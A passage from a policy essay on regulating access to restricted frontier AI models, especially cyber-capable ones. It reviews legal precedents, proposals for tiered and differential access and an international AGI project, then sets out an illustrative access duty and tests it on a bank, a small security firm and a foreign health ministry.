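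But an access duty controls who may use a model and doesn't change its answers. A closer precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened to withdraw federal money from universities that didn't give military recruiters the same access as other employers, and the Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated what law schools did and not what they said. The developer would have a better claim if a regulator ordered it to remove safeguards and produce answers it objected to. Requiring the developer to give HSBC the version JPMorgan already uses avoids most of that problem.

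The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for a few hours a day. But the Court distinguished businesses that are generally open to the public, and a customer with managed access doesn't enter the developer's premises. The developer would do better to argue that the regulated price is too low under *Hope*.

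Forcing a developer to hand over its weights would be much harder to defend. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and a company can't regain a secret once it has been disclosed. Both constitutional claims therefore give a legislature reason to choose managed access, which is also safer, at a price that covers costs.

### Equal quality and access to restricted tiers

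*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes regulating fewer companies than the neutrality law. Its duties apply only to a supplier that customers can't easily leave, that competes with those customers, and that has a lasting advantage over close substitutes. Such a supplier would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, record how its AI steers users towards other services, and offer fair terms to similar customers, with disputes resolved quickly. Auditors would measure the service repeatedly. One suggested warning sign is a gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times or in refused requests over seven days, without a documented reason.

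Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a companion paper with the same main title, works out when a supplier would profit from giving competitors worse service. In the model, one company supplies AI to several rivals and also sells a competing product. It gives its own product better service when

a × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × r × e ÷ q

The left side is what the supplier gains from a quality gap, where *a* is the share of a product's quality that comes from the AI, *m* is the supplier's profit on each sale of its own product, *S* is that product's market share, and *s* is the market share of one rival's product. The right side is the access revenue the supplier loses, where *p* is the access price, *r* is the chance that a rival stays a customer, *e* measures how strongly *r* depends on quality, and *q* is the quality the rival gets.

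Suppose *a* is 0.8, *m* is $100, *S* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, so the left side comes to $19.20. If *r* is 0.5, *e* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, the right side equals the access price. At $25 the supplier has no reason to favour its own product, but it gains one if a regulator cuts the price to $15 and nothing else changes. These figures are invented, and the model assumes a single supplier and identical rivals. The model still gives a precise reason why a regulator that caps the access price also has to check quality. Besanson recommends against basing prices on costs at all, arguing that this would reduce innovation.

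The companion paper also adds a duty with Project Glasswing in mind. A company that reserves a model for chosen customers would have to:

- publish its reasons in advance;
- admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need; and
- publish the technical conditions for a wider release, and review them periodically.

The law would presume a genuine safety restriction acceptable if it met all three conditions. This is the most useful short rule for restricted models in these proposals. However, Besanson judged that Anthropic's cyber programme, Glasswing, met the conditions in April 2026. That is hard to accept, because Anthropic has not explained why it chose JPMorgan over the big British banks. If Glasswing passes, someone other than the company has to decide whose needs are comparable.

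The economic case for intervening here is also unsettled. Besanson's rough estimate of the yearly effect of restricting cyber models ranges from a $5 billion benefit to a $5 billion loss.

### Tiers for security users

Differential access is a strategy for giving defenders better tools than attackers. A developer assesses what its model can do, decides which defenders it most wants to help, and picks one of three approaches:

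- **Promote Access** suits low-risk capabilities. The developer spreads the tool widely, sometimes by publishing the weights or subsidising users.
- **Manage Access** suits medium and higher risks. Users go through identity checks, and the developer controls which functions each of them can use.
- **Deny by Default** is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give an attacker the powers of a national intelligence agency. Only a few vetted users get in, and others may get a weaker tool derived from the model.

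The strategy ranks defenders by how much depends on them and by how safely they could use the tool. Much may depend on a small water company that is poorly placed to use the tool safely. One suggested scheme would give start-ups early access and money to build security products for such companies. Under another, whoever controls the model, perhaps a government, would use it to imitate a foreign state's attack on a client's systems. The client would learn its weaknesses without handling the model.

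Differential access is advice to developers, so it doesn't oblige them to serve anyone. A developer could follow it and still turn away a bank without explanation. To limit misuse by approved users, it recommends monitoring and narrower tools as the danger grows. These safeguards are sensible because thieves can steal a user's password after the user has been approved.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, rather than the developer, certify each AI system's tier. Tier 1 is for learning and is open to everybody. Tier 2 is for research and development, with more identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, for recorded purposes and without access to the weights.

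The body would score a system for its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, and the highest score would decide the tier. A modest model that somebody offers for running financial markets would therefore go into Tier 3. Toh and Jain express the limit on access as

X ≤ B

X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). B is the highest safe value of X. It falls as the system becomes more capable or autonomous and rises as its developer demonstrates safety.

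The trouble is that X = 0 always satisfies this rule. A company that admitted only JPMorgan, or kept the system for itself, would comply. An access duty needs a minimum as well:

F ≤ X ≤ B

F is the least access that a regulator considers fair, and B is the most access that is safe. For a tool that finds software flaws, F may be well below B. For a model that could help somebody design a pathogen, F may be higher than B, and then no level of access is both fair and safe. The legislature would have to decide which limit to relax.

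Toh and Jain admit that restricting the best systems concentrates power. To reduce this problem, they would require access to both upper tiers for auditors and for testers who look for dangerous behaviour. That would help outside researchers, who can't apply on their own for the upper tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI. The proposal has no rule on prices and no appeal. An appeal would be important because sorting systems into tiers still takes judgement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the UK's AISI for the view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

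### Access for states that stop training

William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) comes closest to proposing the full bargain. Nine founding countries would build AGI together and forbid the most advanced training elsewhere in their territories. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. A country outside the project that also stopped such training would be "in good standing". In return it would get cheap, restricted API access, a share of the equity, and a promise that the members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that continued such training would lose all AI-related trade.

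This offers excluded states money and a security promise as well as service. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. That caveat applies to the draft treaty at the end.

The treaty is less generous than the outline. It omits the word "cheap" and lets a country in good standing buy access only to models that the project has chosen to make "open-access". If Anthropic's products followed that rule, the country could buy Fable, like everybody else, but would have no right to Mythos.

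A country qualifies only if it has verifiably not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission, and has not attacked member countries. The computing limit is fairly loose. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposed AI treaties would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, so some would cover models trained with a millionth as much computation.

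The project decides which countries are in good standing by a two-thirds vote, weighted by equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders together 15%. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% is for sale to new members, including companies, which can't vote. According to the outline, two-thirds of the founding countries must also agree to any major decision, but the treaty text omits this condition. Without it, the United States could sometimes decide alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, at most 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that, just over two-thirds. The omission is probably a slip, and restoring the condition would fix it. Even then, the countries being judged would have little or no say.

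The plan also gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres. The switches protect the other founders if the United States tries to seize control. A country that only buys access would be more exposed to losing service, because any of nine governments might be able to cut it off.

Claire Dennis and colleagues write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that, besides access to AI systems, a leading country could share resources such as computing power and data, or part of the money that AI earns. These are poor substitutes for each other. A payment doesn't repair a hospital's software in time. Computing power makes a country less dependent, but it could also help that country build a dangerous model. One reason the paper gives for sharing is technological self-determination for poorer countries,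 which access through somebody else's servers does little to advance.

### An illustrative duty

The duty below is an illustration drawn from these proposals and the older industries. In this example, Congress imposes it on an American company that is the only supplier of a dangerous cyber capability. The numbers of days are only examples.

1. **Published eligibility test.** A regulator, and not the company, sets the conditions for each class of use. Approved customers renew every year.
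2. **Equal terms within a class.** Customers get the same version, quality and price, and a decision within 14 days. The company's own products count as customers. If capacity runs short, the company rations it by a rule published in advance.
3. **Written reasons.** The company tells an applicant which condition it failed. It may keep sensitive details from the applicant but must show them to the appeal body.
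4. **Independent appeal.** People with security clearance, whom the company neither appoints nor pays, decide within another 14 days.
5. **Reviewed price.** The price can't exceed what the company charges for its nearest unrestricted model, plus the cost of vetting and monitoring.
6. **Notice before cut-off.** The company gives 90 days' notice if it wants to drop a customer for commercial reasons. It can suspend an account at once if it suspects misuse, but must explain itself within two days.

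The existing proposals supply some of these parts:

| Part | Ramzanali and Rajan | Besanson and Celani, with Besanson | Toh and Jain | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | Company publishes its refusal policy | Company publishes its reasons and release conditions | Outside body publishes tier criteria | Conditions for good standing |
| Equal terms | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Written reasons | No | No | No | No |
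| Independent appeal | No | Fast dispute resolution | No | No |
| Reviewed price | No | No | No | "Cheap" in the outline only |
| Notice | No | No | No | No |

Nobody requires written reasons or notice, though Windsurf and the British banks could have used both.

### A British bank

Suppose that on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, a large British bank applies for access to look for flaws in its own payment software. It has a banking licence, a security team and clear authority over the systems it wants to test. If JPMorgan meets the published conditions, so does this bank. It gets an answer by 21 April instead of waiting months.

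That spring the US administration opposed wider access, apparently without issuing a formal order. Under the illustrative duty, an official's private request isn't a valid reason to refuse access, so the government would have had to issue an order or allow the bank access. The bank could at least have challenged an order in court, and British ministers could have objected to it specifically.

The government could still have issued one, as it did on 12 June. Neither the appeal nor the 90 days' notice would have helped, because both bind only the company. The rule therefore settles the bank's dispute with Anthropic but only slightly improves the bank's position against the US government.

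### A small security firm

The next applicant is a firm of three testers that started eight months ago. It scans banks' software for flaws, in competition with Claude Security, and wants to run authorised attacks.

The duty protects this firm from its competitor. Under the equal-terms rule, Anthropic would have needed the regulator's agreement before it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security ahead of its partners' tools. The regulator would also check for unequal treatment by sending identical tasks through the firm's account and through Claude Security, so the firm wouldn't have to accuse the supplier it depends on.

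The firm's problem is the eligibility test. If the regulator adopted Anthropic's condition that an unaccredited testing firm must be at least a year old, the firm would be promptly and correctly refused, and would lose its appeal.

The condition has some justification, because a criminal can register a company in an afternoon and a firm with no record looks much like a front for an attacker. But any test strict enough to stop fake companies will also stop some honest new ones, and established security firms will welcome a stricter one. The appeal body should therefore be able to ask whether a condition is stricter than necessary and whether a safer form of access would be enough. For example, the firm might work through a closely supervised account that can attack only systems whose owners have confirmed their permission.

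If each customer pays for its own supervision, though, the smallest firms may pass the test but be unable to afford the service. The regulator could spread the cost across all customers, so large banks would subsidise their suppliers. That seems reasonable, since banks benefit when more firms compete to test their software, but the banks might object.

### A state outside the holder's alliances

The last applicant is a health ministry that wants to find flaws in its hospitals' software. If its country is non-aligned, like Brazil, the duty applies to the ministry much as it does to the British bank. The case is harder if the American government regards the country as an adversary and the country's intelligence service also breaks into foreign companies.

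The neutrality law would let a developer refuse this ministry. The illustrative duty could in theory do better by creating a class for hospital defence, but the eligibility test would have to establish that the ministry won't share its access with the intelligence service, which no document could prove. Hospitals in many countries run the same commercial software, so a flaw the ministry finds at home can be used to break into hospitals abroad.

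Monitoring is supposed to solve this problem. But to check that the ministry is only defending its hospitals, the company has to see their code and the flaws in it, and the US government might demand the same information. Closer monitoring therefore makes the ministry safer to serve but also gives it more reason not to apply. The ministry is also unlikely to regard an appeal body appointed in Washington as independent.

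Without access, the adversary's hospitals would still get the fixes to widely used software that result from other users' work, but the ministry's own systems would stay unprotected.

Under Forethought's proposal, this country would stop training advanced models in return for access. Even a country that trusted the offer would be at risk, because the project could withdraw access in an afternoon, as the US government did in June 2026, and the country would need years to rebuild its own research. The trade would be safe only with a notice period about as long as the country would need to catch up, but no holder that had just discovered an attack by that country would keep serving it for that long.
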